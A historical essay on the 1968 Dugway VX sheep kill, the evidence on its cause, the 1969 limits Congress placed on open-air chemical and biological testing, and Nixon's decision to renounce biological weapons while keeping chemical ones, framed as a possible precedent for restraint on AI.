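# The 1968 Dugway sheep kill as a precedent for AI restraint

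## What happened in Skull Valley and how the cause was established

The Dugway sheep kill was the loss of some 6,000 sheep in and near Skull Valley, Utah, in March 1968, in the days after the US Army sprayed the nerve agent VX at its nearby test range, Dugway Proving Ground. People concerned with the risks of AI cite it because within two years the United States had restricted open-air testing of such agents and renounced biological weapons. They hope that a visible but non-catastrophic AI accident could lead to similar restraint. But VX is a chemical weapon, not a biological one, and thirty years later the Army still declined to accept responsibility for the deaths.

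### Dugway and VX

The Army set up Dugway in 1942 because it wanted more empty space for chemical warfare research than its Maryland arsenal had. *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway* (Ison, 1995) describes a stretch of sand and sagebrush about 85 miles southwest of Salt Lake City, miles from any road or town. The Army wound the base down after the Second World War and reopened it in 1950, during the Korean War. Local ranchers objected, but state and local officials were in favour. By the 1960s Dugway covered some 800,000 acres, and about 3,000 people, mostly staff and their families, lived in a small town on the base.

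The staff tested both chemical and biological weapons. A chemical weapon poisons its victims with a non-living substance. A biological weapon infects them with living organisms or viruses, so even a small release can multiply in its victims and, with some agents, spread between them. The public sometimes confused the two. Utah Farm Bureau News, a farmers' newspaper that printed a day-by-day chronology of the sheep deaths that same month, called Dugway the Army's "Biological Warfare Center" in an article about nerve gas.

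VX blocks the enzyme cholinesterase. Nerves signal to muscles and glands by releasing a chemical messenger, which cholinesterase normally clears away to stop the signal. With the enzyme blocked, the signal continues. Muscles twitch and then fail, the airways fill with secretions, and the victim suffocates. A drop on the skin can kill a person within about fifteen minutes. VX is an oily liquid, although newspapers called it a gas. *Ophthalmic manifestations and management considerations for emerging chemical threats* (2023), a medical review, explains that VX stays dangerous where it lands because it evaporates slowly. Sarin, the other common nerve agent of the time, evaporates quickly and disperses. Many farm insecticides are organophosphates, like VX, and block the same enzyme, a similarity central to much of the later dispute.

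By 1968, the Army routinely ran open-air tests at Dugway, releasing agents outdoors to measure how they spread and acted. According to Utah Farm Bureau News, the Army told Utah's members of Congress that it had flown more than 100 nerve agent spray trials there since 1953 and that no toxic cloud had ever left the range. Military.com's *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) reports at least 1,100 chemical tests of all kinds. The Army classified most of this work, and few Americans had heard of the base.

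### The test and the deaths

On 13 March 1968 Dugway's staff carried out three operations with nerve agents. They fired artillery ammunition filled with a non-persistent agent, burned about 160 gallons of persistent agent in an open pit, and at 5:30 p.m. had an Air Force jet spray 320 gallons of VX over a target area roughly 27 miles from the nearest sheep.

Most accounts blame the jet. They usually say that one of its two tanks malfunctioned and kept releasing VX as the plane climbed away from the target, so that some of the agent entered the wind higher than planned. The journalist Philip Boffey reported this in *Science* in December 1968, citing three people who had taken part in the investigation, including the Surgeon General. Two later writers who doubt that VX killed the sheep also doubt the malfunction. In *Military.com Doesn't Understand Chem-Bio Warfare*, Albert Mauroni, a specialist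 in chemical and biological defence, objects to the word "leak" and points to test data showing that the crew had deliberately opened one tank only halfway. Steven J. Allen, who wrote a dissertation on the American renunciation of biological weapons, argues in Capital Research Center's *A mighty wind* (2014) that the Army's official investigation recorded no malfunction. But he accepts that a little VX dribbled from one tank for some seconds after the spray run, so he and Boffey differ mainly over whether that was a fault and how much it mattered.

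The weather is also less certain than most retellings suggest. The Army reported southwesterly winds at the time of the test. Jim Woolf (1998) used Dugway's weather records in *Army: Nerve Agent Near Dead Utah Sheep in '68*, a front-page article for The Salt Lake Tribune. He reported that the wind blew from the northwest and then from the west as a small storm front passed. A west wind would have carried airborne agent towards the flocks. A month later, the Defense Department suggested that an evening rain shower could have washed the agent out of the air and onto the grass.

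Sheep near White Rock, on the edge of Skull Valley, fell ill the next day. They seemed dazed, walked stiffly with their heads tilted to one side, and sank to the ground when anyone pushed or frightened them. The Basque herders spoke little English and had trouble explaining the problem to their employer. By 16 March it was clear that the cause was not a familiar sheep disease, and before 1 a.m. on 17 March a University of Utah scientist telephoned Dugway's ecology office to report 3,000 dead sheep. The illness eventually appeared in five herds, four of them in Skull Valley. The fifth grazed in Rush Valley, about 45 miles from the target, and had only a handful of sick animals.

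There is no single reliable count of the dead sheep. Dugway's safety office counted 3,843, while newspapers at the time, and most writers since, give 6,000 to 6,400. The ranchers' claim explains much of the gap. According to Mauroni's essay for the Modern War Institute (2018), they asked for payment for 6,249 sheep: 4,372 that the agent killed and 1,877 that it disabled, which the ranchers shot because they could no longer sell the meat or wool. Axios' *Flashback* (2024) instead adds 600 slaughtered animals to 6,400 dead and arrives at 7,000. The familiar figure of 6,000 is therefore a sound measure of the ranchers' loss, but probably too high a count of the sheep that died of poisoning alone.

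### From denial to compensation

Dugway's officials denied any connection from the beginning. By 18 March veterinarians from a federal laboratory in Logan, Utah, had examined blood and tissue. One of them told Alvin Hatch, who ran the ranch with the heaviest losses, that an organophosphorus compound might be responsible, and advised him to ask the Army about nerve gas. When Hatch did, Dugway's staff assured him they were doing no testing that could harm his sheep. On 20 March an Army spokesman told reporters that the base was "definitely" not responsible.

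That position lasted one more day. Frank Moss, a Democratic senator from Utah, had asked the Pentagon what Dugway was testing just before the sheep began to die, and the Pentagon sent his office a summary of the three operations. On 21 March his staff gave it to the press. Pentagon officials then tried to have it withdrawn as "for official use only". The investigative reporter Seymour Hersh later described the release as an accident in which a young aide made a restricted paper public. But Moss's press assistant said at the time that the paper carried no such marking and that the office stood by its decision. Hatch and several newsmen were at Dugway that day, listening to Army officials explain that their methods could not possibly have harmed sheep or any other form of life. When they got back to Salt Lake City, Utah Farm Bureau News reported, radio and television were already carrying the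 Moss release.

Ranchers later said that the denials had deprived them of the chance to treat their animals. D. A. Osguthorpe, the veterinarian who headed Utah's investigation, told Congress that Dugway had told him it had tested no such agent since the previous July. He said he could have saved some of the sheep if he had known the truth. He may have been too hopeful, since by Mauroni's account the sick sheep did not respond to atropine, the standard antidote.

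For a few days state officials were more certain than their evidence allowed. Governor Calvin Rampton offered nerve gas as his "hypothesis" on 22 March and admitted to "many blanks". Osguthorpe said on 23 March that his team was as positive as medical science could be, but said the next day that nobody had made a final determination. The Army suspended its testing. On 25 March Brigadier General William W. Stone, who led the Army's inquiry, told Utah's congressional delegation that investigators had found lowered cholinesterase in living and dead sheep and in some cattle. He said the Army was "highly suspect" because this was happening "right on our doorstep".

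Lowered cholinesterase was a sign of an organophosphate but did not show which one. Scientists at the National Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared a sample supplied by the Army with water and forage from the valley and with the blood and livers of dead sheep. They concluded that the compounds were "identical", according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate*. The Public Health Service announced the result on 12 April. The centre also called the circumstantial evidence "overwhelming": the Army had released a lethal product the day before the first deaths, the flocks nearest the test fell ill first and most severely, and all of the affected sheep had apparently been downwind.

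In a statement of 18 April, the Defense Department conceded that the evidence "points to the Army's involvement" but maintained that too many questions remained to place blame. Stone's report, more than 1,000 pages long, was similarly guarded. His investigators had isolated probable "traces" of a nerve agent "or similar organic compound" in the valley, and had found a chemical related to Dugway's samples in the sheep's blood, stomachs and livers. Some experts doubted that there was enough of it to kill them.

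In the summer of 1968, before making any admission, the Army approved the main claim, for $376,685, which Mauroni puts at about twice the market value of the sheep. It stated that payment was not a finding of negligence. Ison's figure of more than $1 million includes the investigations as well as the compensation. The payment is weak evidence of the cause. C. Grant Ash, scientific director of the Army's Deseret Test Center, which oversaw such trials, wrote in the 1990s that the generals conceded for political reasons that Dugway "probably" killed the sheep, so that testing could return to normal.

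At House hearings in May 1969, three Army officials admitted under hard questioning that Army nerve gas had killed the sheep, the New York Times reported. They also confirmed that Dugway's information officer had given reporters false information the year before. The House Committee on Government Operations published the hearings as *Environmental Dangers of Open-Air Testing of Lethal Chemicals* (1969). Stone testified that the Army had "finally and definitely" identified the poison in mid-May 1968. If so, the Army knew what the poison was before it paid the claim.

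### The Edgewood reports

The strongest evidence came from the Army's own chemists after public attention had moved on. In 1970 researchers at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, the Army's chemical weapons laboratory, reported that they had found VX in snow and grass samples from the area, which had reached them about three weeks after the deaths. They called the evidence of nerve agent "incontrovertible". They were more cautious about the dose, writing that exposure was difficult to calculate but that "it is possible" the valley had at first held enough VX to kill the sheep. Some later retellings omit "it is possible" and present this cautious estimate as a finding.

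A second Edgewood report, from 1972, described feeding experiments in which sheep that ate grass contaminated with VX developed, by Woolf's account, exactly the symptoms seen in Skull Valley. Sheep that ate grass treated with several common insecticides developed different symptoms. Veterinarians outside the Army had already reached the same view. In April 1970 Kent Van Kampen, the pathologist from the Logan laboratory who had examined the animals in the first days, and his colleagues published "Effects of nerve gas poisoning in sheep in Skull Valley, Utah" in the *Journal of the American Veterinary Medical Association*.

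The Army marked the 1970 report "confidential" and sent it to a few military libraries. It declassified the report in 1978, but hardly anyone outside the military saw it until Woolf obtained a copy and wrote about it in the Tribune on 1 January 1998. A spokesman for the Downwinders, a Utah group that monitors military testing, called it the first documented admission that VX killed the sheep. That claim overlooks the testimony of 1969. Dugway's commander replied that the Army "did not, and still doesn't, accept responsibility". He said that no investigation had identified the precise causal chain, and that the test "may have" contributed to the deaths.

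### The case against VX

Mauroni and Allen think the Army took the blame for something it probably had not done. Their arguments are not frivolous, and both men rely on people who worked at Dugway. But in these essays neither addresses the findings of the 1970 and 1972 Edgewood reports, which bear on nearly every point they raise.

Dugway's scientific director said in March 1968 that the sheep lacked three predominant signs of nerve agent poisoning: laboured breathing, convulsions and salivation. When Dugway's staff gave VX to healthy sheep, the animals either died quickly or recovered, whereas many in Skull Valley lingered for weeks. These were reasonable grounds in 1968 for doubting that VX was the cause. But Mauroni himself notes that Dugway's scientists had no experience of how VX affected sheep, particularly sheep that had eaten it on grass. The 1972 experiments tested that situation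 and reproduced the illness.

They also ask why only sheep died, when horses, dogs and herders close to the flocks stayed well. Diet is part of the reason. The sheep grazed and got their water from snow, while the horses ate alfalfa that the herders brought. There is also a biological reason, which Allen quotes from the historian Jonathan Tucker. Cattle, horses and humans have a second form of cholinesterase in their blood that binds some of the agent before it can reach the nerves, and sheep have almost none. Other animals may also have been affected, since some cattle had lowered cholinesterase and Utah's agriculture department reported affected birds and rabbits. Allen replies that investigators found only about fifteen dead wild animals, a normal number, and he may well be right about that.

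The rival explanation is insecticide. Ranchers had sprayed heptachlor on a range in Skull Valley, by their account on 15 March. State officials discounted it as the cause because the sheep had begun to sicken a day earlier and the herds on the sprayed range had no serious losses. Allen answers that witnesses were unsure of the date, and that Governor Rampton angrily demanded an end to a Dugway intelligence officer's inquiries into the spraying. If Ash remembered this correctly, the governor behaved badly, but the theory is still weak because heptachlor is an organochlorine and does not block cholinesterase as VX does. For insecticide to be the cause, the ranchers would have had to be using some other product and hiding it. Mauroni suspects they were, and he points out that the breakdown products detected in 1968 could have come from an organophosphate pesticide. That is a fair criticism of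 the early tests, but a much weaker objection to the findings of the chemists at Edgewood, who identified VX itself and whose employer had every reason to prefer a different answer.

Distance is the hardest objection to dismiss. Dugway's scientists accounted for about 98 percent of the agent in the test, and Mauroni finds it incredible that the remaining few gallons crossed a mountain range and killed thousands of sheep. Ash thought that the colliding winds would have diluted the cloud until it was harmless. Allen's calculation leads him to the same conclusion, though he calls the calculation simplistic and says he knows of no proper model of how the cloud moved. The Edgewood researchers did not settle the question either, as their phrase "it is possible" shows. Allen adds that healthy sheep brought into the valley later also fell ill. By his estimate the VX should have been nearly gone by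 then, but the samples that Edgewood received after three weeks suggest that it was not.

Allen also raises the possibility of Soviet sabotage, for which he offers a motive but no evidence. Based on the public evidence, it seems very likely that VX from Dugway killed the sheep. It is much less clear how enough of it got there. Finding VX in the snow does not prove that it came from the jet, since the burn pit had also held persistent agent.

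### People in the valley

Fewer than fifty people lived in Skull Valley, about thirty of them Native Americans. Doctors from the Army and the Public Health Service examined residents and reported no effects of nerve agent. The syndicated columnists Drew Pearson and Jack Anderson claimed that a herder and two of the veterinarians had developed suspicious symptoms, and that federal officials had told the two veterinarians to keep quiet about their symptoms.

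Reporters have followed Ray Peck's case most closely. Peck was a supply clerk at Dugway who rented a ranch between two of the stricken herds, though some retellings describe him as a rancher who lost sheep. He was working outdoors there on the evening of the test, and the next morning he ate a handful of fresh snow before noticing dead birds nearby. Deseret News' *Like sheep to the slaughter*, based on Army documents the newspaper obtained 25 years later, reported that several family members had coughs, diarrhoea and trouble breathing that month. Peck described headaches, numbness and bouts of paranoia in the years that followed.

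The blood tests that the Army relied on are inconclusive. Cholinesterase varies widely from person to person, so doctors can recognise a small drop only by comparing it with an earlier reading, which they lacked for the Pecks and most of their neighbours. Peck's level was 6.6, below the normal range of 7.5 to 16.2 given in one Army document, although other documents described such readings as ordinary. Government doctors recommended continued surveillance of people and animals in the valley. The Army then tested livestock, but its released records show no further tests of residents.

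Sanford Leffingwell, a physician at the Centers for Disease Control who reviewed the symptoms for the newspaper, thought the family had probably caught an infection that happened to coincide with the release, and said there was no longer any way to find out. A year later, Deseret News' *Nerve gas likely caused lifelong ills* (1994) described Peck as "likely hurt" by the release, a stronger claim than those records support. Leaders of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, whose reservation lies in the valley, have said that several older residents died soon after the sheep did. Their attorney told Woolf that they suspected a connection but never expected to prove it.

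## How the accident became a national political issue

### Early protest

Scientists were protesting against American chemical and biological weapons before the sheep died. In 1966 the Harvard scientists Matthew Meselson and John Edsall organised a petition to President Lyndon Johnson. More than 5,000 scientists signed it, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), but Johnson's administration did not change its policy.

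Critics had a more immediate target in the Vietnam War, where American forces sprayed herbicides to strip the jungle and destroy crops, and used tear gas against enemy troops. Opponents argued that this broke at least the spirit of the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, which the United States had signed but not ratified. The spraying continued. In August 1969, two zoologists back from Vietnam wrote in *Science* that the herbicide Agent Orange had drifted from targets near Saigon onto crops in friendly areas. Officers told them that the military had responded by switching to a less volatile mixture.

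At first the sheep kill did little to help these critics. For most of 1968 it remained a dispute between the Army and Utah, and the Army's payment to the ranchers that summer removed the most obvious reason to pursue it. Members of Congress from other states also knew little about the weapons. The New York Times complained in an editorial that since 1964 nobody outside the government had been able to work out how much it spent on them, because the Defense Department scattered the research money through its budget under vague headings.

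### McCarthy's questions and Laird's letter

National attention came almost eleven months after the deaths. On 4 February 1969 NBC's programme *First Tuesday* carried an item on chemical weapons and the countries developing them. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from Buffalo, New York, saw it. He later said the programme had shown how little Congress knew, according to Guthrie's *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (2007), a working draft compiled from press reports and government archives.

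McCarthy began to press the government for answers. That July he told a reporter that the Defense Department had advertised in February for help in developing a new chemical cluster weapon. By then many others were asking questions too. The New York Times editorial of 7 April had already credited him with raising "major questions of public policy": whether the United States would answer a gas or germ attack in kind, why nobody had told Americans what to do in a nerve gas attack, and why the testing precautions had failed in Utah. Only the last involved a known accident at home. More than a year after the sheep died, their deaths had become part of a general argument about secrecy.

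On 30 April Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was worried about the structure of the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture". He predicted that the administration would come "under increasing fire" from inquiries, most notably those of McCarthy and Senator J. William Fulbright. He asked for studies to begin immediately so that the National Security Council could take up the subject soon. Four weeks later Kissinger signed NSSM 59, which ordered a review. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official collection of documents, opens with Laird's letter.

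Laird's letter is good evidence that pressure from Congress helped to start the review, because it was confidential and he had no need to flatter the congressmen he named. It is weaker evidence that the sheep kill was important, because Laird does not mention Utah in the passages that Guthrie quotes. The connection to the sheep rests mainly on the questions that McCarthy and the press were asking.

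Meselson testified in secret before Fulbright's Senate Committee on Foreign Relations on the same day, so he could not have influenced the public or Laird's letter. The committee printed a censored text, *Chemical and biological warfare* (1969), on 23 June. Meselson told the senators about a British chemist who had spent time in Cairo and had no doubt that his Egyptian colleagues could make nerve gas. That summer he also urged the British government's chief scientific adviser to help stop such weapons spreading to more countries. His argument was strategic and did not depend on the sheep kill.

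In May, Army officials admitted at House hearings that nerve gas had killed the sheep. Critics could now cite an official admission instead of a disputed inference, but Laird had already asked for his review.

### Project CHASE and the leak on Okinawa

In the same weeks, the Army was defending a plan to get rid of old chemical weapons. Under Project CHASE, short for "Cut Holes and Sink 'Em", it loaded unwanted munitions into surplus ships and sank the ships at sea. Armed forces in several countries had long dumped chemical weapons at sea, often without keeping records. The Army now planned to move 27,000 tons of poison gas to the East Coast, much of it across the country by rail, which alarmed people who lived far from any test range.

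On 12 May the Army postponed the shipments until the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed them. On 25 June an academy panel advised the Army to destroy the gas where it was stored if possible, by neutralising nerve agents chemically and burning mustard agent. The Defense Department agreed within days. The prospect of an accident had been enough to stop the plan once people knew about it, even though the shipments had not yet hurt anyone.

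The next disclosure did involve casualties. Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American control, held one of the largest American stores of chemical weapons overseas, at the Chibana Ammunition Depot. Chemical agent leaked there on 8 July 1969, though some sources give that as the date of the first newspaper report. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 18 July. According to Mitchell (2019), the leak exposed 23 soldiers and one American civilian.

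One of the soldiers, Daniel Plemons, was 19. In *I was exposed to nerve agent on Okinawa* (2019), he recalls that his team was sandblasting old paint off 500-pound bombs filled with nerve agent when he began to have trouble breathing and seeing. He blamed the dust and stepped outside. When he went back in, everyone had gone. He found them behind the building, shouting at him to inject his antidote, which he believes saved his life.

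The American military confirmed that it kept gas on Okinawa only after the newspaper report, according to Ryukyu Shimpo (2011). People protested in Okinawa and mainland Japan, and within a week the United States promised to remove the weapons. There were some 13,000 tons of munitions, containing about 4,300 tons of mustard, sarin and VX. Removing them took until September 1971, partly because few places wanted them. In January of that year Congress prohibited using federal money to bring them to the United States.

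The questions spread to other countries. On 31 July the West German government acknowledged that American forces stored chemical weapons there too. At a staff meeting on 4 August, Laird told his officials to stop using the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare). He wanted them to discuss chemical warfare and biological research as separate programmes, because the combined term "puts us on the defensive much more than we have to be".

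### What Congress enacted

A week later the Senate voted 91 to 0 for an amendment by Thomas McIntyre, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, to control chemical and biological weapons. Guthrie dates the vote to 11 August but notes that it may have been the 12th. After changes, the amendment became section 409 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the annual defense authorisation act, which took effect on 19 November. Section 409 is the most direct legal result of the Skull Valley sheep kill.

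Popular accounts often say that the law banned open-air testing. In fact it set conditions. Congress used its control of spending: the Defense Department could not spend money on an open-air test of a lethal chemical agent, or of any biological agent, within the United States until the Secretary of Defense had taken these steps:

1. He had to determine that the test was necessary for national security.
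2. He had to give the details to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who could ask the Surgeon General to review the dangers to public health and recommend precautions.
3. He had to carry out any precautions recommended.
4. He had to notify the presiding officers of both houses of Congress at least 30 days before the test.

If the health officials' recommendations would have prevented a test, the President could order it anyway for overriding reasons of national security, as long as he explained his decision to Congress as far in advance as practicable. He could also suspend the whole section during a war declared by Congress or a national emergency.

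The same procedure applied to moving these agents to or from military bases, except that the Secretary had to give Congress only ten days' notice. He also had to notify the governor of every state a shipment would pass through. Section 409 did not require him to notify the governor of a state where a test would take place, such as the governor of Utah when the Army planned to spray nerve agent at Dugway.

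The Secretary had to report to Congress twice a year on what the department had spent developing, testing and buying chemical and biological agents, and explain the purpose of each expenditure. The reports covered both lethal and non-lethal agents, but the conditions on testing did not apply to non-lethal chemicals such as tear gas. The government had to give host countries advance notice about weapons kept abroad. In territory the United States controlled, such as Okinawa, it had to notify Congress instead.

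These provisions closely match the year's disclosures. The testing rules correspond to the sheep kill, the transport rules to Project CHASE, the overseas storage rules to Okinawa, and the spending reports to the complaints about hidden budgets. This suggests that Congress was responding to several embarrassments at once, though it does not prove what each senator had in mind. The sheep kill probably mattered most for the limits on testing. Congress might well have legislated on transport and storage without it.

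The final law was weaker than the amendment the Senate had passed. According to Guthrie's summary, the Senate wanted to allow a test only if the Surgeon General found that it posed no hazard, which would have given him something close to a veto. The enacted version limited him to giving advice when another official asked for it. The Senate had also voted to stop all spending on delivery systems for lethal agents. The final law allowed the President to permit their purchase by certifying that it was essential to national security.

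Officials at the time understood that the law set conditions on open-air testing but did not ban it. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), originally secret but since declassified, describes the law as placing "restrictions" on transport and open-air testing. In October 1970 Congress extended the procedure to disposal and required the military to make agents harmless before disposing of them, except in an emergency. This requirement came much closer to a ban, but it was aimed at dumping rather than testing. The testing conditions are still in force, as the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2024) shows, but in 1996 Congress repealed the duty to report spending.

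Writers on Dugway usually say that open-air testing of lethal agents ended in 1969, but the date of the last trial is hard to establish. The Army had suspended its tests in March 1968, twenty months before the law took effect, and had hoped to resume them. Section 409 allowed this, but a senior official would have had to justify each new trial and give Congress a month to object, at a time when nerve gas was in the news. The publicity may have discouraged testing more than the legal conditions did.

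### Secret tests that drew no protest

During this argument, the public did not know that the military had also run tests in American cities. In 1950 a Navy ship sprayed bacteria over San Francisco, and in 1966 Army researchers released bacteria in the New York subway. The military wanted to learn how a biological attack would spread, and used species it believed to be harmless. Most Americans heard about these experiments only in the 1970s. The U.S. Army (1977) then compiled a history of its biological warfare activities in the country since 1942.

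At least one such experiment took place in Washington. Guthrie quotes a report, which he dates to June 1969, from Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland. Its researchers wanted to know whether a saboteur could poison the drinking water in a federal building, and they chose the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration. After testing a way to remove the chlorine from the water, they forced a stand-in for a biological agent into the system through a drinking fountain. They did not tell the people who worked there or the staff who ran the building. "We were not challenged, and apparently undetected," they wrote. The public learned of the test in September 1975, when a senator read from the report at a hearing.

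The events of 1969 suggest that people react to more than visible harm. Project CHASE caused an outcry before anyone was hurt, while the sheep kill, with thousands of dead animals and a strong suspect, took most of a year to become a national issue. The city tests lacked any publicity, whereas the sheep kill was difficult to keep secret because the Army could not hide carcasses on other people's land. Section 409 would not have prevented a repeat of the experiment at the Food and Drug Administration, which took place indoors and used a stand-in instead of a real weapon.

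## Why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones

### The review

Kissinger ordered the review in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), which he addressed to the secretaries of state and defense, the director of central intelligence, the president's science adviser and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He asked them to describe the threat, existing policy and the alternatives. He did not address it to the Joint Chiefs, the president's senior military advisers, but their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, received a copy. Ronald Spiers of the State Department chaired the committee that had to combine the agencies' contributions into a single paper.

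National Security Council staff found "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" for either class of weapon. The last general presidential guidance, issued in 1959, allowed the use of both whenever it would make the armed forces more effective. The government withdrew it in January 1963. In 1966 the defense secretary proposed new wording to the secretary of state, but three years later Spiers's committee still found no document setting out a full policy.

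The Pentagon delayed the work. Its military staff and its civilian analysts wrote papers that contradicted each other on whether biological weapons were worth having. Spiers wrote to Kissinger about the delay, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October, according to the U.S. State Department.

Meanwhile, Britain had given the reviewers a proposal to consider. On 10 July 1969, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, it presented a draft treaty that would ban the production, possession and use of biological weapons and leave chemical weapons for later. The United Nations would investigate complaints, but there would be no routine inspections. Many delegations disliked separating the two kinds of weapons, and in September the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against both. Still, the British draft showed that a government could deal with biological weapons separately.

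Officials from nine agencies and staffs argued over the committee's paper in the White House Situation Room on 30 October. The minutes survive as the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Kissinger, in the chair, asked for biological and chemical weapons to be treated as separate subjects. By the time the paper reached Nixon, he had four options on biological weapons:

1. Keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons.
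2. Keep only incapacitating weapons, which would make enemy troops ill for days without, in most cases, killing them.
3. Keep no weapons, but continue research for both attack and defence.
4. Keep no weapons, and limit research to defence and to guarding against technological surprise.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the fourth.

### The case against biological weapons

The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, had reached the same conclusion that summer, recommending that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stockpile. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the recommendations in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) summarises the memorandum and notes that Kissinger also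 received studies from Meselson, his former Harvard colleague, on the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness.

One objection to biological weapons was that retaliating with them would be slow. A country attacked with germs would have to notice the attack, deliver its own agent and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. DuBridge put the incubation period at perhaps two weeks, with another two before retaliation took effect. The weapons' effects were also hard to predict, since nobody knew how far an epidemic might spread. And the United States already had nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack more credibly than a threat to retaliate with disease.

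Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs on 30 October, had trouble answering these points. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic started in Western Europe might spread to the East. Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared. His best example of a use for incapacitating agents was the capture of an island, where the defenders would develop a high fever within two to four days and be ill for a week or more. When Kissinger asked whether the fever might kill people who were already weak, Vannoy acknowledged that there would be some deaths, possibly among children and the elderly. Vincent McRae, from the science adviser's office, said there was little data to show that the weapons would work even on an island.

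The Joint Chiefs had better arguments than this exchange suggests. The biological weapons were cheap. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the finished version of the committee's paper, puts the cost of the whole biological programme at about $36 million a year, compared with some $172 million for the chemical one. Rebuilding the biological programme from nothing would take two to three years. A footnote in the same paper records a view that the agents were controllable in most uses, "based on results of testing to date". Ed Regis, whose history of the programme is the subject of Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, thinks Nixon ended it at the height of its success.

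Vannoy himself said that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire them before it could build a nuclear bomb. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gained little from owning a cheap means of mass killing and would be worse off if poorer countries acquired one. This gave it a reason to want biological weapons banned.

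### The meeting of 18 November

Nixon opened the decisive National Security Council meeting by calling the matter "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge" (minutes reprinted in Mauroni, 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had come prepared to say that his agency knew very little about Soviet capabilities.

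Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, spent most of his time on chemical weapons, which he wanted as a modest deterrent stationed close to any likely front. He also asked to keep the existing biological stockpile, which he measured "in terms of pounds, not tons", and the option of producing more. A plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days.

Only Wheeler defended that position, and he did not do so for long. After DuBridge questioned the value of biological retaliation, Wheeler said that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like to see "a minimal" research programme "pointed to defense". This was close to the fourth option. William Rogers, the secretary of state, soon remarked that there was not really much disagreement.

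Laird was the most forceful speaker. He wanted to renounce biological warfare, which he thought had no deterrent value, and he complained that the committee's paper contained no plan for handling Congress and the public. He had told Kissinger by telephone the evening before that biological research could be supported but biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". Nixon agreed that the committee's paper was not good. He asked for a simple statement within 48 hours and said that public relations were very important.

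### What Nixon announced

On 25 November Nixon briefed members of Congress and then spoke to the press. His detailed instructions went to the agencies the same day in a secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The table covers the public statement, the secret order and the February 1970 decision on toxins.

| Class | Use in war | Stocks and research |
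|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, lethal and incapacitating | Renounced altogether | Stocks to go; research for defence only |
| Lethal chemical weapons | No first use (existing policy); retaliation allowed | Stocks kept to deter and retaliate |
| Incapacitating chemical weapons | No first use (new) | No disposal ordered |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Exempt from the renunciation | No new limit |
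| Toxins (February 1970) | Renounced, including in retaliation | Stocks to go; research for defence only |

Nixon also promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate and supported the aims of the British draft treaty. Under the order, officials were also to stop using the term "CBW".

In his written statement, Nixon renounced the first use of chemical weapons but did not mention that the United States would keep its chemical arsenal. A reader could easily have taken the chemical and biological halves of the statement as equivalent, and some people still do. In his introduction to the declassified documents, Wampler says the decision ended offensive biological "(and chemical)" programmes, although the order he reproduces provides for a chemical "retaliatory capability".

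The limit on research was also open to dispute, because the order allowed whatever offensive research was needed to work out defensive measures. Vannoy had said in October that nobody could test defences without some offensive weapons to test them against. By July 1970 Laird was planning to cut spending on biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to dispose of stocks that included 220 pounds of anthrax.

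Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had left out toxins, which are poisons made by living things. DuBridge classed them as chemical weapons because they cannot multiply. But the United States could make them only by biological means, such as growing bacteria. It had about 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating bacterial poison. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of producing toxins by either biological or chemical means. Nixon instead gave up all toxins, however they were made, because it would have been awkward for a government that had just renounced germ warfare to keep growing bacteria for weapons.

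### Why a chemical accident cost the biological programme

Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept the chemical arsenal, even though the embarrassments over the Utah sheep kill, the gas shipments and Okinawa had all involved chemical weapons.

At the meeting on 18 November, Laird said that "CW and BW should not be put together", because combining them led people who opposed biological warfare to oppose chemical warfare as well. He considered chemical weapons necessary for deterrence and warned that the country was "on the verge of losing" them. He wanted to renounce biological weapons, which nobody could defend in public, and then argue separately for keeping chemical ones. He had been urging his staff to separate the two since August. Near the end of the meeting, Nixon said, "We have mixed CW and BW together and should get them separated."

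Mauroni also reads the minutes this way. He concludes that Nixon meant to keep and modernise chemical weapons while eliminating the biological programme, and he regrets that Congress did not respect the distinction. Most of the agencies thought biological weapons useless for other reasons, so it would be unfair to call the renunciation merely a public relations manoeuvre. But Laird's reasoning explains why Nixon kept nerve gas despite the outcry over it.

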